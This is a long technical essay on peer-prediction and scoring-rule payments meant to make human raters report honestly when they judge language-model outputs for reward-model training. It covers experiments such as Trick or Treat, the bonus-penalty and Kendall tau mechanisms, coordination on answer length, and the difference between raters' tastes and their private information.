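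A developer could give its raters the same assurance at almost no cost, but it might not be true. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that honesty maximizes expected pay only if everyone else is honest and all the other assumptions hold, which nobody can guarantee in advance. In one survey of energy experts, forecasts that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% earned a high truth serum score, as did forecasts of a rise of 51% or more, but forecasts in between earned a negative score. An expert who expected a 40% rise would have scored higher by giving either of the other two forecasts. Survey participants are unlikely to discover such patterns, but raters who work for the same developer for months might, and they would then have reason to distrust its other instructions.

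### When people can see what pays

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested what people do when they see the payments and have time to learn from them. It recruited 1,988 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a game about Halloween. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the candies are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, or type B, where 70% are M&M's. Each player secretly receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The type of house stands for the quality of an answer, and the candy stands for a rater's signal.

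The clown paid according to a table based on a known prior, as in the method of Miller and colleagues. The instructions presented misreporting as perfectly acceptable. Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. The players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of everyone's earlier reports. Each player's bonus was her average payment over the game.

In the first version, a player who received M&M's expected \$0.92 for saying so and \$0.67 for lying if the others were honest. A player who received gummy bears expected \$0.90 and \$0.57. Honesty was therefore the best reply to honesty by a comfortable margin. But if everyone always claimed M&M's, each player got \$1.50. The researchers then changed the payments three times to make this kind of coordination less attractive:

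| Version | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all always give the same answer | Games that settled on fixed, uninformative reports | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$0.91 | \$1.50 for M&M's, \$1.20 for gummy bears | 46% on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| 2 | \$0.98 | \$1.50 for either | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| 3 | \$0.90 | \$0.80, and not an equilibrium | under 5%, with one player differing from the rest | none |
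| 4 | \$0.50 | \$0.15 | under 2% | none |

Players in the second version had no financial reason to prefer either candy. They settled on gummy bears because these were slightly more common, and some explained this reasoning in the exit survey. The third and fourth versions prevented most groups from coordinating on fixed reports, but didn't make the players honest. In the third, more than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin.

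Another 411 games had a single player, who received a flat \$0.90 per round. Two thirds of these players were honest throughout, compared with 15% in the first version, 20% in the third and 16% in the fourth. The incentive payments therefore seem to have made people less honest. The comparison isn't perfect, because the players on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's reports.

Several features of the game made coordination easier than it would be for a developer's raters. A developer doesn't have to show raters one another's reports, and it can match them with different peers every time. The paper suggests random rematching as the next experiment. It also tested payments for a single question with a known prior, whereas Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment gives zero for constant reports. But that may not be enough to produce honesty, since no group became honest in the fourth version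 of the game, which also made constant reports unprofitable.

The most important difference is that looking at the candy took no effort. Flat pay gives people no reason to lie, but it also gives them no reason to check anything. An experiment on payments for raters should therefore use private information that takes some effort to get.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) ran such an experiment. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of blue and yellow marbles was the "true" one. They could guess immediately, or first do an unpaid chore to draw a marble from the true box. One group received a flat fee, another bet on whether their own guesses were right, and a third made "peer bets" on other participants' guesses, a payment similar to a Bayesian market. People who bet on their own guesses did the most chores. People who made peer bets did fewer, but significantly more than those on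 the flat fee, and the additional draws made guesses more accurate. The researchers explained the payments completely and gave no hint that honesty was best, so such an assurance cannot explain the result. This experiment is the best evidence that these payments can make people put more effort into gathering information.

In a second study, peer bets led participants to admit 10% more violations of infectious-disease guidance, but participants also said they understood the task less well. The advantage of bets may depend on details, since Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025) found that a Bayesian market did no better than flat pay at producing truthful reports.

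Weaver and Prelec had also tested the truth serum without the assurance, in an experiment where participants were told nothing about honesty and only saw their score change after each answer. Participants claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned which answers raised their score. In *Trick or Treat*, learning from payments made people less honest, because the highest payments went to those who ignored their candy.

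Explaining a payment can cause errors. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a proper scoring rule that converts scores into chances of winning a fixed prize, the method Miller and colleagues had suggested for raters who dislike risk. Participants who received details of the payments gave more false reports than those who didn't, and the errors pulled their stated probabilities towards 50%. When the researchers presented the same incentives as a plain choice, most people didn't choose the option with the best chance of winning. The correct probabilities were known in this study, and participants didn't have to guess what other people would do, a difficulty that peer prediction adds.

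Comparing people with a trusted group may be easier to explain. Karger and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to a flat fee, a proper scoring rule based on actual outcomes, or a payment for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting. Participants paid to predict the superforecasters' forecasts were more accurate than those paid a flat fee. They were about as accurate as those scored on outcomes, spent as much time and consulted as many sources. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* notes that participants may have treated the superforecasters as a stand-in for the truth, which they would be less likely to do with people like themselves. It also says that experts would be unlikely to share private information under such a payment, since the reference group probably wouldn't have it.

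A few researchers have used peer prediction for real work. Garcin and Faltings (2014) reported in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets on their public polling platform. In an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, students graded one another's quizzes for extra credit. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) recount in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* that students rewarded by a peer prediction payment graded more accurately than those under simpler schemes. The improvement was small, and a 2023 study by Timko and colleagues found a similar one among online workers. In both cases the researchers described the payment's basic features to participants, so the description may have contributed to the improvement.

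None of these experiments paid people to judge the outputs of language models. Chen and colleagues intend their payment for people who do this work, but they tested it on simulated rankings and a dataset of people's sushi preferences. The closest evidence from paid people comes from the content analysis and the graded quizzes. Those tasks required reading and judgement, but not the kind of specialist check that would find an obscure drug interaction.

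### Agreeing on the length of an answer

A rater can avoid the work of checking an answer by judging it on a surface feature, such as its length. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that such features undermine even the mechanisms that pay raters more for honest reports than for giving the same report every time.

Suppose that half the drug answers are long, that length has nothing to do with quality, and that every rater reports "flaw" for the long ones. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, each rater then averages 0.5 per answer, the same as raters who split the batch by order, but shuffling the answers doesn't prevent this strategy. Honest raters average 0.115. With the payments scaled to cover 50 cents of effort, going by length earns \$6.51 per answer for no work, while honesty earns \$4.84 before subtracting the effort.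 Going by length is also an equilibrium, because a rater who knows that the others do it does best to do the same.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's theorem still holds, but it assumes that raters have only one piece of information about each answer. Gao and colleagues prove that once raters have two, no prior-free payment can distinguish reports of one from reports of the other. If honest raters earn more under some patterns of signals than others, the surface feature may have a higher-paying pattern than the quality judgements. If all patterns pay the same, the feature pays at most as much as quality, but raters who use it save the effort of checking.

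Gao and colleagues then assume that the developer can get *trusted reports* on a few answers, for example from a specialist. They compare two methods in which the developer scores a rater against these reports on a randomly chosen share of answers. For the remaining answers, one method pays a flat amount and the other uses peer prediction. They prove that the flat-payment method needs no more trusted reports than the other for all the prior-free mechanisms they consider, and that it makes honesty a rater's best strategy whatever the other raters do.

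The drug example shows why adding peer prediction can do harm. Let the specialist always be right, and score a rater by her agreement with the specialist on the answer in question, minus her agreement with the specialist's verdict on an unrelated one. An honest rater averages 0.192 and a rater who goes by length averages zero. At \$10 per point, the developer has to check a share $p$ of the answers such that

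$$p \times \$10 \times 0.192 = \$0.50$$

which gives 26%. If the developer adds Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for the unchecked answers, also at \$10 per point, raters who all go by length earn \$5 for each of those. Honesty by everyone then pays better only if the developer checks at least 75% of the answers. A rater who expects the others to go by length needs even more checks, 79%, before honesty pays for her alone. The peer payment rewards her for joining whatever the group does, and the specialist's checks have to outweigh that reward.

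Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost nothing, as when a teacher awards grades, and minimize only the number of checks. A developer that pays in money also has to consider how much it pays raters. Suppose it uses no peer prediction and has the specialist check exactly five of each rater's 100 answers. Each point must then be worth about \$52. With a constant added so that nobody owes money, an honest rater averages \$3.10 per answer, which is \$1.74 less than under the peer payment. The saving covers the specialist if she charges less than about \$35 per check. But the rater's total depends much more on luck. The rater's pay for 100 answers has a standard deviation of about \$68 around an average of \$310, compared with about \$28 around \$484 when peers score every answer.

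The argument also needs raters to settle on the same feature, and the theorems show only that they would earn more by doing so. The *Trick or Treat* players, who had no surface feature to use, reached a common answer by watching one another's reports. Raters who work separately may think of length, formatting or grammar, and if they choose differently they lose most of the benefit. However, *Trick or Treat* reports that crowd workers constantly exchanged information on forums, which the researchers had to monitor to prevent discussion of the experiment. Length is also such an obvious feature of a language model's output that raters might settle on it without discussion.

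A developer can defend against features it knows about, such as length, by treating them like categories of task. For length, it takes the unrelated answers from among those of similar length, so raters who go by length earn zero and honest raters earn as much as before. The developer can't do this for features it hasn't thought of.

Peer prediction can also let a few checks encourage honesty among unchecked raters, if the developer treats raters differently from one another. Gao and colleagues describe a design by de Alfaro and colleagues (2015) that arranges students in layers. The teacher checks the top layer, and the mechanism scores each lower layer against the one above it. Top-layer students have to be honest to match the teacher, so the students below them have to be honest to match them, and so on down. Honesty is then the only equilibrium if every student knows which layer she is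 in. The result about trusted reports doesn't cover this design because that result assumes the mechanism treats all raters alike.

Trusted reports do have an advantage when knowledge is rare. Under every peer payment considered so far, the pharmacist who found an obscure interaction earned more by hiding it, because she expected her peers to miss it. If the specialist would find it too, the pharmacist earns 0.8 points on a checked answer by reporting the flaw and loses 0.8 by hiding it. The method fails where no trusted report exists, for instance when only the user who wrote a prompt knows what she meant. It also fails if the specialist misses the interaction too, since the pharmacist would then lose money for reporting it correctly.

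### Whether the payments measure quality

A payment that makes honesty the best strategy on average can still reward a careless rater more than a careful one. A mechanism avoids this if it has what Burrell and Schoenebeck call *measurement integrity*, meaning that its payments can serve as a measure of the quality of each rater's reports. At a minimum, raters who do better than the median should earn more than the median. A more demanding version requires the payments to rank all raters correctly, or to show how much better one is than another. Their example is a student who deserves a B but receives an A with 80% probability and an F with 20%. She has good reason to complain even though her grade may be fair on average.

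The careful rater outscored a lazy one about 90% of the time over 100 separately scored drug answers, but would do so only about 77% of the time over 30. Small numbers of graded items are normal in the peer grading that Burrell and Schoenebeck study, where a student might grade three to six submissions for each of about ten assignments.

They tested mechanisms in a simulation with artificial students who differed in their behaviour, and on real peer grades from four semesters of a course. For measurement integrity they calculated how well payments separated better graders from worse ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They also let some graders follow dishonest strategies and recorded how much these graders gained.

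Most mechanisms from the peer prediction literature measured quality poorly compared with simple baselines, and the ones that measured it best were also the easiest to exploit. A mechanism's theoretical guarantee only roughly predicted how well it withstood the dishonest strategies, and implementation choices that the theory ignores affected the results. These results come from computer simulations of one particular setting, with strategies that the researchers chose. Real graders might think of better strategies or, like the players on flat pay, not look for any.

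Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, had earlier simulated payments on three million peer assessments from edX, an online course provider. They too measured how much scores vary, which affects fairness and how easily participants can learn from their scores. According to Burrell and Schoenebeck, Shnayder and Parkes also showed that the self-predicting assumption, which Radanovic and Faltings's single-question mechanism relies on, is likely to fail in peer assessment, especially when there are many possible grades.

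Burrell and Schoenebeck improved some of the mechanisms on both counts by combining them with a statistical model of how graders make errors. This gives up some of the generality that theorists had worked for, because the developer has to assume a form for the errors, but it extracts more information from each report. For a developer with only a few dozen comparisons from each rater, that may matter more than a guarantee that holds for every possible prior.

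## 2024 to 2026: payments for pairwise comparisons and rankings

Payments that draw on many similar tasks require the tasks to be alike before raters evaluate them and unrelated to one another. Reward-model data often doesn't meet this requirement. For example, InstructGPT's contractors ranked several outputs for each prompt, and the comparisons within a ranking are related because a rater who prefers X to Y and Y to Z will almost always prefer X to Z. Since 2024, theorists have designed payments that use this dependence.

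### Why comparisons don't fit the earlier payments

In one example, raters compare three answers, X, Y and Z, to a question about two medicines. All six quality rankings are equally likely. A rater orders two answers correctly with probability 0.7 if they are next to each other in the true ranking, and with probability 0.9 if they are the best and worst. Two honest raters who compare the same pair make the same choice 66% of the time.

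Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment subtracts the rate at which two raters would match by chance, which the developer measures on unrelated tasks. This still works if the unrelated pair comes from another prompt and the developer shows the two answers in random order. Chance matches then occur 50% of the time, and an honest rater earns 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16. The payment can fail without the random order. If the developer always shows a newer language model's answer first, and that answer wins 80% of all comparisons, a rater who prefers the first of two evenly matched answers gains by choosing the second. This is because a peer will choose the first answer only 66% of the time, which is less than the 80% average.

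The "unrelated" pair is still related to the first if it comes from the same prompt. A rater who prefers X to Y has evidence that X is good, so she expects a peer to prefer X to Z with probability 0.58. Subtracting agreement on that second pair halves her incentive from 0.16 to 0.08. Shared outputs also cause a problem for payments that estimate a quantity from a whole batch. Kong's determinant payment, for example, multiplies results from two batches, and the product has the right average only if the batches are independent. They aren't independent if both contain comparisons of the same outputs.

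Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, say the existing mechanisms cannot be applied to comparisons. This claim seems too strong when a developer collects one comparison per prompt and shuffles the order, but it is fair when the developer collects many comparisons of the same outputs.

### Scoring a choice through a third answer

Their mechanism asks each rater for a single comparison, and no two raters need to judge the same pair. Suppose Anna compares X with Y. The developer picks a third answer, Z, and asks Ben to compare Z with Y and Carla to compare Z with X. Each report is +1 if the rater prefers the first-named answer and −1 otherwise. Anna receives

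$$s_i s_j - s_i s_k$$

where $s_i$ is her own report, $s_j$ is Ben's and $s_k$ is Carla's. She gets a bonus for matching Ben and a penalty for matching Carla, so the authors call this a *bonus-penalty payment*.

Anna's payment differs from zero only if Ben's and Carla's choices put Z between X and Y. If Carla prefers X to Z and Ben prefers Z to Y, their choices imply that X is better than Y. Anna then gets 2 for choosing X and loses 2 for choosing Y, which would make the three preferences circular. If Z beats both X and Y or loses to both, the peers' choices don't determine the order of X and Y, and Anna gets nothing.

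Suppose Anna honestly prefers X to Y. The table shows how likely each order of quality now is, and what her peers would choose in each case:

| True order, best first | Probability, given Anna's preference | Ben prefers Z to Y | Carla prefers Z to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 23% | 30% | 10% |
| X, Z, Y | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Z, X, Y | 23% | 90% | 70% |
| Y, X, Z | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Z, Y, X | 10% | 70% | 90% |
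| Y, Z, X | 3% | 30% | 70% |
| Weighted average | | 58% | 42% |

Her own report is +1 if she is honest, so she matches Ben with probability 0.58 and Carla with probability 0.42. Each match is worth 2 points more than a mismatch, which gives

$$\text{honest:}\quad 2(0.58-0.42) = 0.32 \qquad\qquad \text{lying:}\quad 2(0.42-0.58) = -0.32$$

A single payment depends heavily on luck. An honest rater receives 2 points in 29% of cases, nothing in 58%, and −2 points in 13%. The developer can reduce this variation by averaging over several third answers and pairs of peers.

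If every rater always picks the first answer shown or tosses a coin, they all average zero points. Blind choices are still an equilibrium, but they pay less than honesty. If all raters reverse their choices, they average the same 0.32 points as honest raters. *Carrot and Stick* does not model the effort of checking. In this example, a rater who guesses averages zero, so the developer would have to pay about \$1.56 per point to cover 50 cents' worth of effort. If the developer also adds 2 points to every payment so that nobody owes money, an honest rater would average about \$3.63 per comparison.

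### What the guarantee rests on

The main assumption is *strong stochastic transitivity*. If raters favour X over Y and Y over Z, they must favour X over Z by more than either:

$$\Pr(X \text{ beats } Z) > \max\{\Pr(X \text{ beats } Y),\ \Pr(Y \text{ beats } Z)\}$$

A developer that trains a reward model in the usual way already assumes strong transitivity, because the Bradley–Terry model implies it. Under that model, if X beats Y 70% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time, the score differences add up, so X beats Z 84% of the time. The mechanism also requires each answer to be equally likely to win before anyone reads them, and it treats raters as interchangeable. It assumes that raters share a prior, but the developer doesn't need to know it.

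The proof compares Ben with Carla. Suppose X really is better than Y. Then Z should do better against Y than against X, wherever Z stands:

- If Z is the best of the three, strong transitivity means that it beats Y more often than it beats X.
- If Z is in the middle, it usually beats Y and usually loses to X.
- If Z is the worst, strong transitivity means that it loses to X more often than it loses to Y.

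The same argument applies in reverse if Y is better. Averaged over all possible orders, Ben is more likely than Carla to match Anna, whichever answer she prefers. Chen, Feng and Yu call this property *uniform dominance*. It makes honesty Anna's best reply to honest peers, because the bonus is for matching Ben. They show that if all raters use the same strategy, the only other equilibria are reversing every choice and ignoring the answers. They do not rule out better-paid equilibria in which raters use different strategies, but argue that these would require complex coordination.

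They also prove that no other kind of payment works for every set of three reports with uniform dominance. The developer can only rescale the formula or add an amount that doesn't depend on the rater's own report.

Lying can earn more than honesty if raters satisfy only a weaker form of transitivity, in which they favour the better answer in every pair. Suppose they order neighbours correctly with probability 0.9 but the best and worst answers with probability only 0.6. A rater then earns −0.21 by being honest and 0.21 by lying. This could happen if neighbouring answers are drafts that differ by a sentence, so the better one is easy to see, while the best and worst differ so much in length and structure that they are hard to compare. In the three-answer example, honesty earns more than lying as long as the raters' margin above 50% on the extremes is more than half their margin on neighbours.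 If they order 90% of neighbours correctly, they must order more than 70% of the extremes correctly.

The mechanism also requires extra comparisons. For each pair of outputs that a developer wants to compare, it must find a third output and collect comparisons between it and each of the first two. Chen, Feng and Yu show that six times the original number of comparisons is always enough. They count each of the three pairs in both orders, so a developer that reverses the sign of a report to get the other order needs at most three times as many. A developer that already compares every pair among nine outputs needs no extra comparisons. One with two outputs per prompt would need to generate a third, although the additional comparisons also provide training data.

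### Tests on sushi rankings and music listeners

*Carrot and Stick* applies the payment to a dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The main test uses 249 women from a similar background who had all spent more than five minutes on the task. For each woman, the researchers repeatedly drew three kinds of sushi and two peers, took the comparisons from the recorded rankings, and averaged 100 payments.

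About 76% of the women earned a positive amount, compared with about half when random choices replaced everyone's rankings. The women's average payment was 0.137. In the full dataset, the average was 0.138 and 78.5% of people earned a positive amount. Payments were positive on average even though the data only partly met the theory's assumptions. In the main group, strong transitivity held for 69% of the sets of three sushi, while ordinary transitivity held for all of them.

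Nobody in this test received the payments or had a chance to lie. The test shows that honest rankings would usually have paid more than random ones, but not how paid raters would behave. Reversing every choice reverses the sign of the payment, so the 24% of women whose payments would have been zero or negative would have done at least as well by reporting the opposite of their preferences.

A second test used Last.fm, a music site where users can add one another as friends. Each user was asked whether she listened to a certain artist, and the same formula paid her for giving the same answer as a friend and penalised her for giving the same answer as a stranger. For Lady Gaga, honest answers earned 0.37 on average and random answers almost nothing. For the Beatles, honest answers earned 0.137, and the payments worked less well for artists with few listeners. The test shows that the formula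 can be used for questions other than comparisons, as long as the developer knows which of two peers is more likely to agree with a rater, whatever that rater has observed.

### Paying for agreement on whole rankings

A rater who ranks several answers gives more information than a single comparison, and a simpler payment may then be enough. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), Chen and colleagues, now joined by Grant Schoenebeck, pay each rater one point for every pair of answers that she and a peer put in the same order, and deduct one for every pair they order differently. For $M$ answers this comes to

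$$\binom{M}{2} - 2d_\tau$$

where $d_\tau$, the *Kendall tau distance*, is the number of pairs on which two rankings disagree. With three answers, identical rankings earn 3 points and opposite rankings earn −3. The developer adds up the scores against all of a rater's peers.

This is output agreement applied to pairs. In the original drug example, output agreement failed because a rater who found a flaw still expected her peer to find none. Comparisons have no such usually correct answer. If the two answers being compared look alike beforehand, each is equally likely to win, so a rater who prefers one will think her peer is more likely to prefer it too.

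To apply this to the three answers, suppose a rater produces the correct ranking with probability 0.42. She swaps either pair of neighbours with probability 0.24 each, moves the best answer to last place or the worst to first with probability 0.04 each, and reverses the whole order with probability 0.02. These numbers give the same accuracy as before, 0.7 for neighbours and 0.9 for the extremes. An honest rater then averages 0.96 points against one honest peer. If she swaps the top two answers in her report, she averages 0.48, and her chance of reaching every score also falls:

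| Score against one peer | Honest ranking | Top two answers swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 22% |
| 1 or more | 74% | 62% |
| −1 or more | 94% | 90% |

Chen and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so the mechanism is stochastically dominant truthful.

Their main condition is *stochastic order consistency*. If a rater's impressions of any two answers are swapped and her other impressions stay the same, the version with those two in their true order must be more likely, whatever her impressions were. The condition allows raters to differ in accuracy. It holds in the Thurstone model, where each rater sees an answer's quality plus normally distributed noise, and in the Mallows model, where rankings become less likely the more pairs they get wrong. It can fail if raters occasionally make enormous errors of judgement.

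Under this condition, given everything a rater noticed about the answers, a peer is more likely to agree with each of her comparisons than to contradict it. She therefore has no reason to distort her detailed impression when she reduces it to a ranking.

The proof turns a false ranking into the honest one by repeatedly swapping two adjacent answers that the rater has put in the wrong order. Turning the report Z, Y, X into the honest ranking X, Y, Z takes three swaps. Each swap changes only one comparison. If five peers agree with the corrected order of those two answers and three disagree, the swap raises the rater's score by four points. If three agree and five disagree, it lowers her score by four. Everything else being equal, stochastic order consistency makes a majority in favour of the correction at least as likely as an equally large majority against it. Each swap therefore never lowers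 the rater's chance of reaching any given score, so the honest ranking gives her at least as good a chance as the false one.

### Shuffling, shortlists and partial rankings

Paying raters for agreement gives them a reason to coordinate. If they all rank the answers in the order shown on the screen, each earns the full 3 points instead of 0.96. The developer can prevent this by shuffling the answers separately for each rater, so that ranking by screen position earns zero on average. Chen and colleagues prove that honest ranking then earns at least as much as any joint strategy that doesn't depend on how the answers are labelled. They also prove that the only other such strategy that earns as much is for every rater to reverse their honest ranking.

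They also suggest rephrasing the answers for each rater, so that raters can't recognise them by their wording. This could cause problems for the drug answers, because rephrasing might remove the error a rater is supposed to find, or add a new one.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling doesn't prevent raters from coordinating on length or another surface feature. Raters who all ranked by length would earn the full 3 points. The bonus-penalty payment has the same weakness, since raters who always pick the longer answer would average 0.67 instead of 0.32.

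The payment also works if raters rank only some of the answers. The developer scores each rater against one randomly chosen peer, using only the pairs that both have ranked. Adding up the scores from several peers would still make honesty best on average, but could break the stronger guarantee. Suppose Anna believes the order is X, Y, Z, and each of three peers has compared a different pair. The two peers who compared X with another answer are accurate, and the third is close to guessing. If X is actually the worst answer, Anna's honest ranking will probably contradict both accurate peers. Reporting Y, X, Z makes her less likely to contradict both, so a rater who mainly wants to avoid the lowest score might lie.

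Every pair that a rater ranks must have some chance of appearing in her peer's set. This is easy to arrange when there are only a few answers, but it requires more overlap between raters' sets than *Carrot and Stick*, where raters never need to judge the same pair.

Raters can also name the best few answers without ranking them, or sort the answers into tiers. If two raters each shortlist three of nine answers, each answer on both lists earns 9 points, and the developer subtracts 9 from the total. Two random shortlists share one answer on average, so a rater who guesses averages zero. The developer has to fix the size of the shortlist or tiers in advance, which is awkward when the number of flawed answers varies. A rater who finds a dangerous error in seven of the nine answers must still shortlist three, including at least one with such an error.

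### How well agreement tracks quality

Chen and colleagues simulated 25 raters who each ranked 30 items, with quality and noise drawn from the Thurstone and Mallows models. Honest raters were more likely to reach any given level of pay than raters who reported a random ranking, submitted a fixed ranking, reversed the order or made a few random swaps. Raters who made a few swaps came closest to the pay of honest raters.

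On the sushi data, the recorded rankings earned more over most of the range of payments but not at every threshold, so the dominance held only in part. These data are the most like real raters' reports, so the guarantee for every threshold may not carry over to a developer's own raters. The data also record food preferences, rather than anything that one person could know and another could miss.

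A second set of simulations measured how sharply a rater's pay falls as her judgements become noisier, relative to how much her pay varies by chance. In the Thurstone simulations, Kendall tau agreement increasingly outperformed six alternatives on this measure as the number of items grew, including the bonus-penalty payment, two mutual-information payments and versions of Zhang and colleagues' stochastically dominant mechanism. This suggests that, for rankings, stochastic dominance need not make payments less accurate. However, raters of language model outputs typically rank far fewer than 30 items, so the advantage may be smaller for them.

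Payment based on Kendall tau agreement suits rankings because it uses every pair in them, and it allows for raters of different ability. The bonus-penalty payment suits a developer that collects only a few separate comparisons from each of many raters.

### Effort and influence

Neither theory fully models the effort of checking, or raters who want to influence the result. In 2025, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan proposed a model in which raters choose both how much effort to make and whether to be honest (*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*). They define three properties that a good mechanism should have: *uninformed equilibrium incompatibility*, *ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility* and *effort competitiveness*. Judging by its name, the first rules out blind answering as an equilibrium. That would go further than *Carrot and Stick*, which only makes blind answering pay less.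 In the abstract, they say only that they "hope to prove" that their mechanism, *Acyclic Peer Agreement*, has all three properties, and no version with proofs seems to have appeared since.

Other researchers assume that raters care about the result. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who misreport to steer the trained model towards their own preferences. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) defines a mechanism as truthful if honest workers get more long-term influence or pay than they could by misreporting.

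### When most raters prefer the wrong answer

Both of the main papers assume that the answers look alike beforehand and that raters lean towards the better one. The pharmacist's situation can break both assumptions. Suppose she compares a polished answer that overlooks a drug interaction with a plain answer that mentions it. She knows that 70% of her peers will prefer the polished one. If a match earns one point and a mismatch costs one, she expects

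$$\text{honest:}\quad 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4 \qquad\qquad \text{conforming:}\quad 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$$

This is the Kendall tau payment for two answers. The bonus-penalty payment doesn't make honesty pay more than conforming. If a rater's peers see a third answer as halfway between the two in quality under the Bradley–Terry model, her payment is about −0.42 if she reports honestly and 0.42 if she conforms.

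Chen and colleagues recognise this danger but argue that it is smaller for comparisons, since each comparison a rater makes is evidence of what her peers will choose. That is plausible if her only information is a noisy impression of quality, but the argument fails if she also knows which mistake her peers will make. She will still report honestly when she expects them to agree with her, so the developer loses her judgement when she expects them to be wrong, which is when it would add most.

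*Carrot and Stick* describes quality assessments of language model outputs as a case where people widely agree on rankings, and predicts problems mainly where opinions are polarised. Its example is an early adopter of new phones whose pay depends on two people who care more about price and ease of use. The pharmacist has the same incentive to misreport, but she wants the same things from an answer as her peers do. They would probably agree with her if they knew about the interaction.

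Paying pharmacists to be honest would not by itself correct the reward model. Suppose 5 of every 100 raters are pharmacists and 70% of the others prefer the polished answer. If the pharmacists conform and choose the polished answer too, the fitted reward model scores it 0.92 higher than the other answer. If they honestly choose the other answer, the gap is still 0.69. A good fix must therefore either change what the other raters choose or give the pharmacists' reports more weight.

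Chen and colleagues prove that changing the scoring formula can't solve the problem in general. If stochastic order consistency fails, there are situations where honesty is not an equilibrium under any fixed payment that depends only on peers' reports and favours the correct order when the peer is perfectly informed. The developer then has to change the answers raters see, the choice of peers, or the information it collects.

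The developer could rewrite both answers in the same style before showing them to raters. If 10% of peers then notice the missing interaction and the rest choose at random, the plain answer gets 55% of the choices, the pharmacist earns 0.1 for being honest, and the reward model correctly scores the plain answer slightly higher, by 0.20. But the rewriting must preserve every factual error, and the developer would have to collect judgements of style separately.

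The developer could also score pharmacists against other pharmacists. This fits the general scheme in *Carrot and Stick*, which needs only two peers, one of them more likely than the other to agree with the rater. If 90% of pharmacists would notice the interaction, a pharmacist who answers honestly earns 0.8 on average from simple agreement with another pharmacist. Honesty still earns her more than dishonesty if the developer matches her with another pharmacist in more than a third of cases. The developer has to know who the pharmacists are and hire several for the same question, and it gains nothing if most pharmacists would miss the interaction too. To correct the reward model, it must also give their choices more weight than the crowd's.

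Asking raters for forecasts may help if the crowd overestimates its own size. Suppose 70% of raters choose the polished answer, but the typical rater forecasts that 80% will. The plain answer is then surprisingly popular, so the developer can select it. The pharmacist also gets a higher information score from the truth serum for choosing the plain answer (+0.41) than for choosing the polished one (−0.13). This advantage disappears if the forecasts are accurate or too low.

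If a reliable specialist is available, the developer can have the specialist check some comparisons. If an honest choice earns 1 point on a checked comparison, a false one loses 1, and peers score the rest, the pharmacist earns more on average by answering honestly once more than 29% of comparisons are checked. Checking 5% is enough if each checked comparison counts at least 7.6 times as much as an unchecked one, but her pay then varies more.

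## Personal taste and private information: why they need different mechanisms

When a rater disagrees with her peers, recorded choices don't show whether she knows something they don't or has different tastes. The developer should treat the two cases differently, because payments that bring out hidden facts can also suppress unusual tastes, and rules for settling differences of taste can discard facts.

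### Five objections out of ten

Suppose ten raters read the answer about the two medicines and five object to it. If they object because they dislike its chatty tone, a reward model trained on these votes would neither favour nor penalise the tone, which fairly summarises the raters' tastes.

If the five object because each of them found a flaw, the answer is very probably flawed. As before, 20% of such answers are flawed, and raters find a flaw in 70% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones. Each finding therefore multiplies the odds of a flaw by 7, and each failure to find one divides them by 3:

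$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.1}\right)^5\times\left(\frac{0.3}{0.9}\right)^5 \approx 17$$

Odds of 17 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.95. With four objections the probability would be 0.45, and with three only 0.04. A majority vote combines these reports poorly because it would be tied just when the evidence becomes strong.

The result depends on how accurate the raters are. If they raised false alarms on 30% of sound answers, a five-to-five split would be equally likely for flawed and sound answers, and the probability would stay at 0.20. The result also depends on the raters working separately. If all five objectors relied on the same outdated reference, their objections would provide little more evidence than one objection.

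At first, a rater who found no flaw puts the probability that one exists at 8%. If she then learns that five of her nine colleagues found one, she should raise that probability to 95%. But a rater who enjoys the chatty tone has made no mistake, and five complaints about it give her no reason to enjoy it less.

| | Personal taste | Private information |
|---|---|---|
| What an honest report describes | What the rater likes | What the rater noticed or knows about the output |
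| Why she might misreport | To pull the model towards her own taste | To avoid the work of checking, or to match her peers |
| Whether others' reports should change her view | No | Yes, if the others are reasonably accurate |
| How the developer should combine reports | Decide how much each person's taste counts | Estimate the fact, weighting reports by accuracy |

Some raters have both private information and a personal preference that gives them a reason to steer the result. For example, a rater who wants the model to recommend a certain drug may hide a flaw she found.

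### Voting and paying for influence

When raters' tastes differ, the developer has to decide whose to follow, and raters may misreport to influence that decision. Suppose ten raters vote on a model's tone. Four vote for formal, four for neutral and two for chatty, and the developer breaks ties in favour of formal, so formal wins. If one of the two raters who voted for chatty likes formal least, she gains by voting for neutral instead, which then wins by five votes to four.

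Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is almost unavoidable. If a voting rule involves no chance, lets people rank the options in any order, and can produce at least three outcomes, then either somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting or the rule always gives the same person her favourite among those outcomes. Economists call a rule *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

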